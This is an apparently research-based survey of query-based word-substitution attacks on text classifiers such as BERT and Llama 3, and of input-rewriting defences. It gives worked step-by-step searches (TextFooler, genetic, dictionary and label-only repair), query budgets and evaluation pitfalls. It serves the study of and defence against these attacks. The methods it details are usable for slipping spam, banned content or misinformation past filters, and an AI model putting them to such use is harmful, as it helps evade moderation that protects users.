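# Query-based word-substitution attacks on text classifiers, and how rewriting the input disrupts them

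## What the attacker sees, changes and counts as success

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". In a query-based word-substitution attack, the attacker starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly, replaces a few words with near-synonyms, submits the new version, and keeps trying other swaps until the returned label changes. To defend against this, the classifier's operator rewords every incoming text, for instance by paraphrasing it, and classifies the new wording instead. This often restores the right label because the attacker chose the swaps for one exact wording.

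The victim classifier is the model under attack. A query is one text sent to the classifier and the answer it returns. An adversarial example is an altered text that the classifier mislabels, even though the alteration should not have changed the true label.

A classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores usually add up to one, and researchers read them as confidence, such as 0.93 for spam and 0.07 for not spam. How an attack can proceed depends heavily on whether the attacker sees these scores or only the label "spam".

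People have the clearest incentive to attack a classifier when its label decides whether anybody reads the text. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spammer who edits an email until it gets past the filter. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds content moderation and misinformation detection. Most results in this literature, however, come from film reviews and news topics, where people have little reason to cheat. Three datasets recur: IMDB (film reviews of about 200 words, labelled positive or negative), SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews, with the same two labels) and AG News (short news items in four topics). The attacked model is usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers train further on labelled examples of the task.

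### Kinds of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's architecture and parameters and can compute how each word affects the output. Few operators give attackers this access. A transfer attack doesn't require it. The attacker builds adversarial examples against other models, called surrogates, and hopes that they also work on the victim. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, say that transfer attacks still need to know the victim's architecture to be effective, whereas Liu and colleagues use an ensemble of surrogates and assume no information about the victim. A query-based attack needs neither white-box access nor surrogates. The attacker instead learns from the victim classifier's answers, each of which requires a query.

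Query-based attacks also differ in what the classifier returns. A score-based attack uses the confidence in each label, while a label-only attack, which many papers call "hard-label", uses only the winning label. Researchers disagree about which is more realistic. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that most real-world services return no confidence scores. Saxena (2020) reported in *TextDecepter* that the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft did return them, while a toxicity filter on a social media platform did not. Saxena's distinction seems more useful, because a programmer who pays for a classification service may well get scores, while a person whose post has been removed learns only the filter's decision.

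The first attacks on text needed white-box access. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the derivatives of a film-review classifier to pick replacement words. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71, made the classifier wrong on all 2,000 of its training reviews, but the method did not require replacements to be similar in meaning to the original words. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, restricted replacements to synonyms and used only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. Their genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of candidate texts, succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews they tried. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a simpler word-by-word search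 that also worked against BERT and became a standard baseline. Label-only attacks appeared in 2020, first from Saxena and then from Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), who used a population-based search in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*.

### The attacker's problem

Write the text as a sequence of words, $x = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$. Let $f_c(x)$ be the victim classifier's score for label $c$, and $f(x)$ the label with the highest score. The attack starts from a text that the classifier gets right, so $f(x) = y$, where $y$ is the true label. The attacker then looks for a text $x'$ such that

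$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad d(x, x') \le \sigma, \qquad \text{queries spent} \le Q.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the new text is from the old one, $\sigma$ is the largest distance allowed, and $Q$ is the query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one text. Some papers set a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance, which is equivalent. Guo and colleagues look for the most fluent and most similar $x'$ that can be found within the query budget.

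A score-based attacker can track progress through the margin, the score of the true label minus the highest score of any other label:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x').$$

The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers in general, likewise describes score-based attacks as a loop that lowers the margin until it crosses zero or the budget runs out. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, the classifier first classified a film review as negative with 78% confidence, a margin of 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" in three places, "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The review was then classified as positive with 59.8% confidence, so the margin had fallen to about −0.20. A label-only attacker would have learned only whether the margin had changed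 sign.

Scores also tell the attacker where to cut. The importance score of a word is the fall in confidence in the true label when the attacker deletes or masks that word:

$$I_i = f_y(x) - f_y(x \text{ without } w_i).$$

It costs one query per word, and most score-based searches begin with it.

The first condition, $f(x') \neq f(x)$, does not take meaning into account. It holds even when a swap turns a positive review into a negative one and the classifier correctly changes its answer. The distance limit has to rule out such cases, but it is an imperfect stand-in for preserved meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a line of Shakespeare, where replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes only one word but also changes the meaning. Human readers have to judge how often real attacks do this.

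### Where the substitutes come from

The oldest source of substitute words is a dictionary such as WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. An attacker can look up a word there and choose from its synonyms.

Many attacks use word vectors instead. Each word's vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the words that appear near it in large collections of text. Ordinary vectors are poor at identifying synonyms because opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar sentences and so end up close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) adjusts existing vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms, moving synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. This takes less than two minutes on a laptop. An attacker can then use a word's nearest neighbours as candidate replacements. Alzantot and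 colleagues took the 8 nearest and used a language model to keep the 4 that best fitted the surrounding words, while Jin and colleagues took up to 50.

The third source is a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. The attacker blanks out a word and takes the model's most likely fillers. The BAE attack, which *destroR* (2025) lists alongside TextFooler as a standard baseline, works this way. The fillers suit the sentence better than a dictionary's suggestions do, but they can change its meaning, since "good" and "bad" both fit "the film was ___".

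Further filters then remove some of the candidates. TextFooler does not replace function words such as "the", and it accepts a substitute only if it is the same part of speech as the original. It also uses a sentence encoder to turn the text with and without the swap into two vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them must exceed a threshold. Many attacks also cap the share of words changed; Alzantot and colleagues allowed 20% for film reviews.

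These settings strongly affect the results. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack, but when Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints, the genetic search did better. Much of TextFooler's apparent lead had come from looser limits. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to set common limits for comparing defences: sentence similarity of at least 0.84, at most 50 synonyms per word, at most 30% of words changed on AG News and 10% on the longer IMDB reviews, and a query budget of 50 times the number of words. That budget is about 2,200 queries for an average AG News item and about 10,400 for an average IMDB review. Gupta and colleagues set no query limit, reasoning that this is the hardest test for a defence.

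### Ways of rewriting

The defender can rewrite the input with similar tools. In paraphrasing, a language model restates the whole text; *GenFighter* (2024), for example, uses a paraphraser built on T5, a general text-to-text model. Translation usually goes into another language and back. Synonym replacement swaps individual words, much as the attacker does, but without trying to change the label. A trained text-to-text rewriter learns from examples to undo attacks. Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on a training set and trained T5 to turn each altered text back into the original, including the partly altered versions produced during the search. They also trained it on ordinary texts paired with themselves, so that it would leave them unchanged.

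Any of these rewriting methods can be fixed, meaning the same input always becomes the same output, or random, meaning the method draws a new version each time. With random rewriting, an attacker who sends the same text twice may get two different answers.

### Counting success

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Papers often also report the average number of queries per text as a rough measure of the effort an attack takes.

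Accuracy under attack and attack success rate have different denominators, and a count makes the consequence visible. Li and colleagues report that BERT on AG News had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and an accuracy under TextFooler of 19.1%. On 1,000 texts that means 945 correct before the attack and 191 after it. The attack succeeded on 754 of 945, or 79.8%. (They report 79.6%; a gap that small could arise if they attacked only a sample of the test set.) Now suppose a clumsy rewriter that costs the classifier many ordinary texts and leaves the same 191 correct at the end:

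| Out of 1,000 texts | Classifier alone | With an invented, clumsy rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 945 | 800 |
| Lost to the attack | 754 | 609 |
| Still correct | 191 | 191 |
| Accuracy under attack | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Attack success rate | 79.8% | 76.1% |

The rewriter has protected no additional text and has made the classifier mislabel 145 texts that nobody attacked, yet the attack's success rate has fallen. Success rate should therefore be reported with clean accuracy.

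Metric names also don't reliably show how a result was calculated. Saxena defines attack success rate as the difference between accuracy before and after the attack, which for BERT alone would be 75.4 points. Gupta and colleagues report an "adversarial accuracy" equal to 100 minus the success rate. For BERT alone, that would be 20.2%, slightly above the 19.1% of all texts still classified correctly after the attack.

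### Static tests and live-query tests

With a rewriter $r$ in front of the classifier, the output label is $f(r(x'))$. There are two ways to test such a system, and they can give very different results.

In a static test, the researcher first attacks the unprotected classifier and collects texts with $f(x') \neq y$. The researcher then rewrites these texts and counts how often $f(r(x')) = y$. In a live-query test, every query passes through the rewriter, and the attacker uses the protected system's answers to search for an $x'$ with $f(r(x')) \neq y$.

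A model's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on whether the attacker queries that model or reuses adversarial texts made against another one. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, in an experiment without any defence. They trained BERT on SST-2 and attacked it with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 5.66%. They then retrained the model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. The second model scored 45.36% on the adversarial texts made against the first, but 3.46% when they ran TextFooler against it directly. On IMDB, the corresponding figures for the retrained model were 76.64% and 1.64%.

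So a static test can overstate a system's robustness by 40 or even 70 points, partly because the adversarial examples were selected for being texts that the original classifier gets wrong. Its accuracy on them is zero, so any change to the system, however arbitrary, can only raise it. A rewriter that repairs half of them has had some effect, but the reseeded model shows how small a change can be enough to repair such examples.

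Static tests are still useful for checking whether rewriting repairs texts that were crafted without access to the rewriter, as in a transfer attack or when an operator rechecks old posts. When someone attacks a deployed service, the rewriter handles every text they send, so only a live-query test shows how well they would do. That attacker may be running a standard search without knowing that the rewriter exists. An adaptive attacker, who knows about it and changes the search accordingly, is even harder to stop.

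Papers don't always make clear which test they ran. Si and colleagues had to email some authors to find out.

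## How an attack searches when it can read confidence scores

Suppose an attacker could replace $W$ words in a text, each with $T$ possible substitutes. Counting the original, each of these words has $T + 1$ options, so there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts. With 20 words and 50 substitutes each, that is about $10^{34}$, far too many to try. Confidence scores make the search manageable by showing which swaps help before the predicted label changes. If a swap lowers the true label's score from 0.92 to 0.70, the attacker can keep it and add another.

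### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler first ranks the words by their importance scores, deleting each word in turn, and then replaces them. Sometimes a deletion alone flips the label to some other label $c$. In that case Jin and colleagues add the rise in confidence in the new label, $f_c(x \text{ without } w) - f_c(x)$, which moves the word further up the ranking. The program sorts the words by score, drops stop words such as "the" and "when", and works down the list. For each word it does the following:

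1. Fetch up to 50 candidates whose word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of the original word.
2. Discard those that fail the part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks.
3. Send each surviving version to the victim classifier.
4. If any version flips the label, return the one closest in meaning to the original text and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers confidence in the true label the most, if any of them lowers it, and move on to the next word.

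If the list runs out before the label flips, the attack has failed.

Only step 3 uses queries, since the attacker can run the filters on their own computer. Loosening the filters can reduce the number of queries an attack needs, even though more candidates reach the classifier. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, the average number of queries against BERT on IMDB fell from 1,134 to 884, presumably because the wider choice contained more damaging substitutes and the label flipped sooner.

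In the paper's explanation, that check compares the new text with the original, but in its pseudocode, the check compares the new text with the current, already altered version. Under the pseudocode version, a dozen swaps in a long review could each pass the check and still add up to a large change.

### A worked search

In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "The plot is dull and predictable" negative with 0.92 confidence. For brevity, the attacker in this example skips stop words from the start and has three substitutes for each remaining word.

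| Queries | Text sent | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original review | 0.92 |
| 2–4 | The review without "dull", "predictable" or "plot" | 0.61, 0.78, 0.90 |
| 5–7 | "dull" becomes "tedious", "bland" or "drab" | 0.88, 0.71, 0.55 |
| 8–10 | "drab" stays, and "predictable" becomes "expected", "unsurprising" or "foreseeable" | 0.58, 0.52, 0.44 |

The importance scores are 0.92 − 0.61 = 0.31 for "dull", 0.14 for "predictable" and 0.02 for "plot", so the attacker starts with "dull". None of its three substitutes flips the label, but "drab" lowers the confidence to 0.55, so the attacker keeps it. Replacing "predictable" with "foreseeable" then lowers the confidence below one half, and the classifier labels "The plot is drab and foreseeable" as positive with 0.56 confidence. The attack takes 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10 queries. TextFooler as published would need 13, because it also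 scores "the", "is" and "and" before it drops them.

Three words with three substitutes each allow $4^3 - 1 = 63$ altered reviews, and the attacker tried only six of them. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best swap available at each word and never goes back. The attacker would therefore not discover if "bland" worked better than "drab" in combination with "foreseeable", or if "plot" had a very damaging synonym despite its low importance score.

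### How the cost grows

The count in the example generalises easily. For a text of $n$ words, if the attacker tries $T$ substitutes for each of the first $k$ words in the ranking, the cost is

$$Q = 1 + n + kT.$$

In the worst case, the attacker tries to replace every word, so $k = n$ and $Q = 1 + n + nT$. More typically, the attacker tries a fraction $\alpha$ of the words, so $k = \alpha n$ and $Q = 1 + n(1 + \alpha T)$. For a fixed $\alpha$, the total number of queries grows linearly with the length of the text, and the number used to test replacements grows in proportion to the number of substitutes per word.

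Jin and colleagues' measurements against BERT fit this fairly well. Their attack averaged 166 queries for single-sentence film reviews of 20 words, 357 for news items of 43 words, 1,134 for IMDB reviews of 215 words and 4,403 for articles of 885 words in a fake-news dataset. That is between 5 and 8.3 queries per word, with fewer per word on the longer texts.

For an average IMDB review, the attack used about 216 queries on the original text and the deletions, which left about 918 for substitutes. It used at most 50 of these per word, so it must have tried to replace at least 18 words on average. It changed about 13 words, or 6% of the review, so if the averages describe the same reviews, it found no useful substitute for several of the words it tried.

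A more thorough greedy search dispenses with the ranking. In every round it tries every substitute at every position that it hasn't changed yet, and keeps the best single swap. The first round costs $nT$ queries, the second $(n-1)T$, and $k$ rounds cost

$$T\left(kn - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\right).$$

If longer texts also need more swaps, the thorough search's query count grows with the square of the length. For two swaps on the invented review, the thorough search needs 1 + 9 + 6 = 16 queries and the ranked search needs 10. On a 215-word review with 10 substitutes per word and 13 swaps, the thorough search needs about 27,000 queries, while the ranked search needs about 350 if the top 13 words suffice.

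Beam search extends the thorough version by keeping several partly altered texts from one round to the next, so a swap that looks second-best at first can still end up in the final text. This multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number of texts kept.

### PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE

A word can matter a great deal to the classifier and still be a poor target, if none of its synonyms does any damage. PWWS, an attack from 2019 whose name stands for "probability weighted word saliency", takes this into account when it ranks the words. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, describe its score as a product. The first factor is the fall in confidence when a marker for an unknown word takes the word's place, and the second is the largest fall that any of its substitutes achieves:

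$$I_{\text{PWWS}}(w) = \big[f_y(x) - f_y(x_{w \to \text{unknown}})\big] \cdot \max_{s}\big[f_y(x) - f_y(x_{w \to s})\big].$$

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet. The better ranking takes more queries because the attacker has to test every substitute for every word before choosing where to start. On the invented review, the ranking alone would take 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 queries, more than the full search with the other ranking.

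BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, take their substitutes from a masked language model. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) points out that both still rank words much as TextFooler does.

*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) ran both attacks against a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews. BERT-Attack used 787 queries on average and BAE used 805, but BERT-Attack succeeded on 99.58% of the texts and BAE on only 55.31%. Each attack kept the settings from its original paper, so the gap in success may be due as much to what each was allowed to change as to the quality of its candidates.

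### Genetic and particle-swarm searches

The searches described so far add word swaps to one text, or to a handful in beam search. Genetic and particle-swarm searches instead keep a population of altered texts and mix them.

Yoo and colleagues describe the genetic search that Alzantot and colleagues introduced. It starts with 60 copies of the text. In each copy, it picks one word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and replaces it with the most damaging substitute. It then scores each copy by how far confidence in the true label has fallen. The search ends if the best copy flips the label. Otherwise, that copy passes unchanged into the next generation, along with 59 offspring. Each offspring combines words from two parents, with better-scoring texts more likely to be chosen as parents, and then has one more word swapped. The search runs for at most 20 generations.

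Particle-swarm search also runs 60 texts for up to 20 rounds, but it records the best version that each text has reached. In every round, the program changes each text by drawing one of its possible swaps, then mixes the result with that text's best version so far and with the best version that any text has reached. To draw the swap, it first generates every possible substitution at every position, so each round takes a great deal of computation.

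Neither search ranks the words first. Unlike a greedy search, both can combine good swaps that arose in different texts. Both also involve chance, so two runs on the same review may end differently.

With $p$ texts and $g$ rounds, the number of queries grows as $g \cdot p \cdot T$ for the genetic search and $g \cdot p \cdot n \cdot T$ for the particle swarm. On the invented review, filling the first generation of a genetic search would take 60 × 3 = 180 queries if the attacker didn't store earlier answers. Only 63 altered reviews exist, so trying them all would take fewer queries.

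### Comparing searches fairly

To separate the effect of the search from that of looser limits, Yoo and colleagues ran all of these searches on the same texts with the same substitutes and constraints in 2020. These are their results for BERT on Yelp business reviews, with substitutes from WordNet and no limit on queries:

| Search | Attack success rate | Average queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
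| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 238 |
| PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 395 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Greedy over all positions | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, carrying eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The particle swarm gained about 21 points over TextFooler's ranking but needed about 120 times as many queries. The genetic search also beat TextFooler's ranking, as Morris and colleagues had found, but the greedy search over all positions did slightly better with less than a fifth as many queries. Yoo and colleagues compared the genetic search with the eight-text beam search on 15 combinations of victim, dataset and substitute source. The genetic search used more queries in 11 of the 15 and had a higher success rate in only one.

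The choice of substitutes affected the success rate more than the choice of search did. With ranking by deletion, the success rate on the same Yelp reviews was 33.7% with counter-fitted vectors, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, a database that breaks words down into small units of meaning. That 58-point range is much larger than the gap between any two searches in the table. But a larger set of substitutes also applies a looser standard for what counts as the same meaning, so the higher success rate with HowNet doesn't necessarily make the attack better.

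Yoo and colleagues also counted successes at each query budget, up to 20,000 queries on Yelp. The ranked searches were ahead at small budgets, but the greedy and beam searches overtook them as the budget grew. The two population searches lagged. At the smallest budgets, random order did better than ranking by deletion, because the latter used one query per word before replacing any. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

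Random order is only 0.4 points behind the deletion ranking in that table. In an earlier test by Jin and colleagues, replacing words in random order raised BERT's accuracy under attack on single-sentence film reviews from 11.5% to 68.3%, which made the ranking look essential.

The two results can both be correct. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words changed, so a random search that replaced unimportant words couldn't make up for it by replacing more. Yoo and colleagues let the random search continue through the whole text. On reviews that every search flipped, it changed 11.2% of the words, compared with 9.4% for ranking by deletion. So the ranking mainly helps an attacker who may change only a few words. An attacker with no such limit can do nearly as well without it, but has to change more of the text.

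### Saving queries

From 2021 on, several groups tried to reduce the number of queries without lowering the success rate much. Maheshwary and colleagues, who had earlier written the label-only attack with a population search, used two techniques to seek a ranking as informative as that of PWWS with fewer queries.

The first is a separate model with an attention mechanism, which weights each word by how much it contributes to that model's own prediction. It was trained on different data from the victim's, using Yelp reviews when the victim was trained on IMDB and IMDB reviews when the victim was trained on Yelp. It ranks all the words of a text without querying the victim.

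The second device avoids testing multiple substitutes that would have nearly the same effect. A sentence encoder turns each candidate text into a vector. The program draws five random directions and records which side of each the vector falls on. This gives each text a five-digit binary code, and texts with the same code form a group, so there are at most 32 groups. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ agree on any one digit with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. At 10 degrees, they share the whole code with probability $(1 - 10/180)^5$, or about 75%. The program repeats the draw 15 times, keeps the round with the fewest groups, and queries the classifier with one text per group. It then multiplies the largest fall in confidence by the word's attention weight to get the word's final score.

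Maheshwary and colleagues report that their method used an average of 75% fewer queries than four earlier attacks, compared using each attack's own substitutes and constraints. Much of that saving comes from the two attacks that used the most queries. Against BERT on IMDB, the particle swarm attack needed 81,351 queries and their method needed 737. Their method used about a third fewer queries than TextFooler (750 against 1,130), with a success rate only slightly lower (98.4% against 98.8%). It used nearly two-thirds fewer than PWWS (563 against 1,584). In a test on 500 IMDB reviews with a limit of 1,000 queries per review, it found at least 200 more adversarial examples than the best earlier search.

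In one of the paper's own checks, the attack ranked words by attention alone. The ranking itself needs no queries, but the attack used 851 and changed 9.3% of the words, compared with 508 queries and 13.3% for random order. This is puzzling because changing fewer words should normally take fewer queries, unless attention favours words with many synonyms. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

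All of these attacks start from scratch with each new text. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) instead kept every query from previous texts, including the failures, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts from a query's words whether it flipped the label. The attacker then uses the coefficients to rank the words of the next text and no longer needs deletion queries.

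The attack also used earlier substitutions in a text to narrow the search for later ones. If replacing a word lowered the classifier's confidence, the attack recorded the direction from the original word's vector to the substitute's. For the next word, it tried only the roughly 30 candidates, out of 100, whose direction from the original word was closest to the recorded one.

On IMDB this reduced the number of queries in a TextFooler-style search from 1,134 to 404, and BERT's accuracy under attack hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the learned ranking, which on its own lowered the number to 430. Li and Yang also report a fall from 6,493 queries to 212 for the genetic search, but that comparison is less controlled because they took the baseline from another paper and ran their own version with a population of about 5 for up to about 140 generations.

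### Language models as victims

Most of these experiments attacked BERT or older networks. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) also attacked classifiers built on the generative language models GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5 and Llama 3, the newest of which dates from 2024.

Belde and colleagues wanted to find the important words with fewer queries. An earlier method deletes half the text at a time, sees which half matters more, and keeps dividing that half until one word remains. For a 200-word review, this takes about 15 queries to find the first word, while deleting words one at a time takes 200. But it can miss important words, and the attacker has to search again for each additional word. On IMDB it needed more queries than deleting words one at a time (484 versus 425 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT). Belde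 and colleagues therefore used large deletions only to find the most influential part of the text, such as a sentence, and then deleted the words in that part one by one.

The largest reported saving is 25.82% compared with the halving method, illustrated by a fall from 484 queries to 362. Compared with the ordinary single-word search, the saving in the same experiment is 15%. Against Llama 3 on IMDB, that saving almost disappears, with 430 queries for the ordinary search and 415 for the best new one.

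Belde and colleagues found that the larger models were easy to fool. On IMDB, the ordinary search succeeded on 98% of the film reviews that Llama 3 had classified correctly, compared with 99% for DistilBERT. On AG News, the rates were 67% for Llama 3 and 73% for DistilBERT. However, the news attacks changed about 28% of the words, and Belde and colleagues had no human readers check whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

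### An attack from a ready-made dictionary

Enhos and colleagues went further than Li and Yang in reusing earlier work. They collected the swaps that had fooled a sentiment classifier, scored them, and applied the best ones to new reviews. The attacker no longer needs to search each review for important words.

To build the dictionary, they took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB reviews, leaving out stop words and names. For each word they selected 100 reviews that contained it and attacked them repeatedly with a modified TextFooler, recording the swaps that worked. The score of a swap from $w$ to $w'$ is

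$$\text{Score} = C + L + F - S \pm \epsilon.$$

Here $C$ is the fall in confidence in the true label, and $F$ is the share of attempts in which the swap flipped the label. $L$ comes from a simple linear model that estimates how much the swap contributed to the classifier's output. $S$ is a penalty meant to discourage swaps that distort the meaning. The last term raises or lowers the score based on how well the swap works in later attacks. Swaps that turn positive reviews negative go into one dictionary, and swaps that do the reverse go into another.

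The program first queries the classifier for the review's current label and uses it to choose a dictionary. It then applies the highest-scoring swaps that fit the review until the label flips or it has tried 30 swaps. If the label flips, the program undoes each swap in turn and restores only those needed to keep the label flipped.

The attack succeeded on 99.70% of the texts against a BERT classifier fine-tuned on 1,000 IMDB reviews, using 27.49 queries on average. That is 30% fewer than the 39.26 needed by the next most efficient attack, E2A, which learns word importance from a separate collection of texts. Ranking the words in an average IMDB review by deleting each one in turn would take about eight times as many queries as this entire attack.

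These 27 queries do not appear to include those used in preparation. Enhos and colleagues estimate that a full dictionary for IMDB involves scoring about 250,000 word pairs. If each pair took just one query to the victim, that would add 250 queries for each of the 1,000 test reviews. The 27.49 figure also depends on a further 2,000 attacks, run beforehand to adjust the scores. At about 29 queries each, these add another 58,000 queries in total.

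An attacker could avoid these queries by building the dictionary on a different model. Enhos and colleagues also tested this, using a dictionary from a similar model and no earlier attacks on the victim, and averaged 31.22 queries at 97.73% success. That is probably the better figure for an attacker who has to count every query. The dictionary also worked on very different victims. Swaps collected from BERT fooled a convolutional and a recurrent network on more than 96% of reviews, using about 35 queries each, before any adjustment of the scores.

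The comparison with older attacks is less certain. Enhos and colleagues report 106.73 queries for TextFooler against their BERT classifier, while Jin and colleagues measured 1,134 against theirs. The deletion ranking alone would take more than 106 queries on full-length reviews, so either the reviews were shorter or the count left out some queries. The attack has also been tested only on two-label sentiment classification, where a single list of damaging words can work on almost any review.

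### The same dictionary as a defence

Enhos and colleagues built a rewriter from a dictionary of word swaps that fool the classifier. It treats every incoming review as if someone had attacked it. After a spelling check, it looks for words that the dictionary lists as substitutes and puts the likely originals back. If several reversals are possible, it produces several versions, classifies them along with the incoming text, and takes a majority vote. In a tie, it outputs the opposite of the incoming text's label.

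The rewriter seems to have done little harm to ordinary reviews, though it easily could have. Its clean accuracy was 91.9%, the highest of the five defences compared. The lists of swaps overlapped with their reversals by only 4% to 6%, which the paper gives as the reason. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can turn a positive review negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" doesn't necessarily turn a negative one positive.

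The defence was scored on adversarial texts by F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that deserved it) and recall (the share of texts deserving a label that received it). It scored 97.4 out of 100 against TextFooler, 92.4 against BERT-Attack and 88.4 against PWWS. The TextFooler score is the highest of these three, as expected, because the dictionary was built with a version of TextFooler. The score against the paper's own attack was 99.4, which mostly confirms that the rewriter can reverse its own list. The figures for the older attacks all come from static tests. These tests also favour the rule for ties, because when there are only two labels and one is wrong, the other must be right.

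The dictionary rewriter changed only 22.1% of the words that the attackers had put in, but it restored the exact original in 78.7% of those cases. FGWS, an older defence that replaces rare words with more common ones, changed 68.9% and restored the original in 42.0% of those cases. Overall, FGWS recovered about 29% of the original words and the rewriter about 17%, yet the rewriter had the higher F1 against all three attacks. This suggests that an attack often depends on only a few of its swaps, and that undoing those is enough to defeat it.

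The defence did not carry over to other models, although an attacker can use swaps collected from a different model. With a dictionary collected from BERT, the convolutional network's clean accuracy was 62.34%, compared with 90.46% when the dictionary came from that network itself. The operator therefore has to collect swaps from the classifier that the rewriter is meant to protect.

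## How an attack searches when it sees only the label

In the worked search above, the attacker kept "drab" because it lowered the classifier's confidence in "negative". A label-only attacker would have seen "negative" before and after the swap, with no sign that it had helped.

Most label-only attacks therefore start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes. This usually damages the text badly, so the attacker then repairs it by restoring original words and choosing closer synonyms, querying the classifier to check that the label is still wrong.

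Maheshwary and colleagues introduced this procedure in their 2020 label-only attack, which later papers call HLA, HLBB or HLGA. Saxena's slightly earlier attack instead looked for the most significant sentence and then for the critical word in it, according to *TextHacker* (2022).

### Breaking the text, then repairing it

Here is the invented review again, this time with an attacker who sees only labels:

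| Queries | Text sent | Label returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The plot is dull and predictable" | negative |
| 2 | "plot" becomes "storyline" | negative |
| 3 | "dull" also becomes "drab" | negative |
| 4 | "predictable" also becomes "foreseeable" | positive |
| 5 | "plot" returns | positive |
| 6–7 | "dull" or "predictable" returns as well | negative both times |
| 8–9 | "drab" becomes "tedious" or "bland" | negative, positive |

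After query 7, the attacker knows that "drab" and "foreseeable" are both necessary. The attacker uses queries 8 and 9 to look for a better substitute for "dull", and keeps "bland" if it is closer in meaning than "drab". The greedy score-based search never tried this combination. The attacker was lucky to get "foreseeable". With "expected" in its place, the label would have stayed negative after all three swaps, and the attacker would have had to start again.

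HLA follows the same pattern. It picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there one by one, each with a random choice from its 50 nearest synonyms, until the label flips. It then tests each replaced word by putting the original back, and ranks the restorations that leave the label wrong by how close they bring the text to the original meaning. It applies them in that order, closest first, and stops before one would bring back the correct label.

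A genetic search then improves the remaining substitutes. It resembles Alzantot and colleagues' search, but it ranks texts by their similarity to the original because it has no confidence scores. Every text in the population must already fool the classifier.

Against BERT on IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words cut this to 6.0%, and the genetic search reduced it to 3.1%.

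### Why the repaired text lies near the boundary

Researchers call the place where one label gives way to another the decision boundary. The repair leaves the text close to it, even though the attacker never sees the margin. Let $x'$ be the repaired text and $x'_{(i)}$ the same text with original word $i$ restored. If that restoration brings back the right label, then

$$m(x') < 0 \le m(x'_{(i)}), \quad\text{so}\quad -m(x') \le m(x'_{(i)}) - m(x').$$

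The altered text is therefore past the boundary by at most the effect of one word. In the example, "The plot is drab and foreseeable" has a margin of 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12. Changing "foreseeable" back to "predictable" raises it to 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

TextFooler stops at the first swap that flips the label, so undoing that last swap brings back the right label, but undoing an earlier one may not. HLA guarantees the same for the swap at which it stopped restoring original words. A more careful repair extends the guarantee to every remaining swap by continuing until restoring any single original word would bring back the right label.

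### What guides the repair

HLA's genetic search uses many queries. To improve one substitute, it may test the original word and all 50 synonyms, so a generation of about 30 texts can take some 1,500 queries. In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier label-only attacks assumed unlimited queries to the victim classifier. They set out to make the repair work with a limited number.

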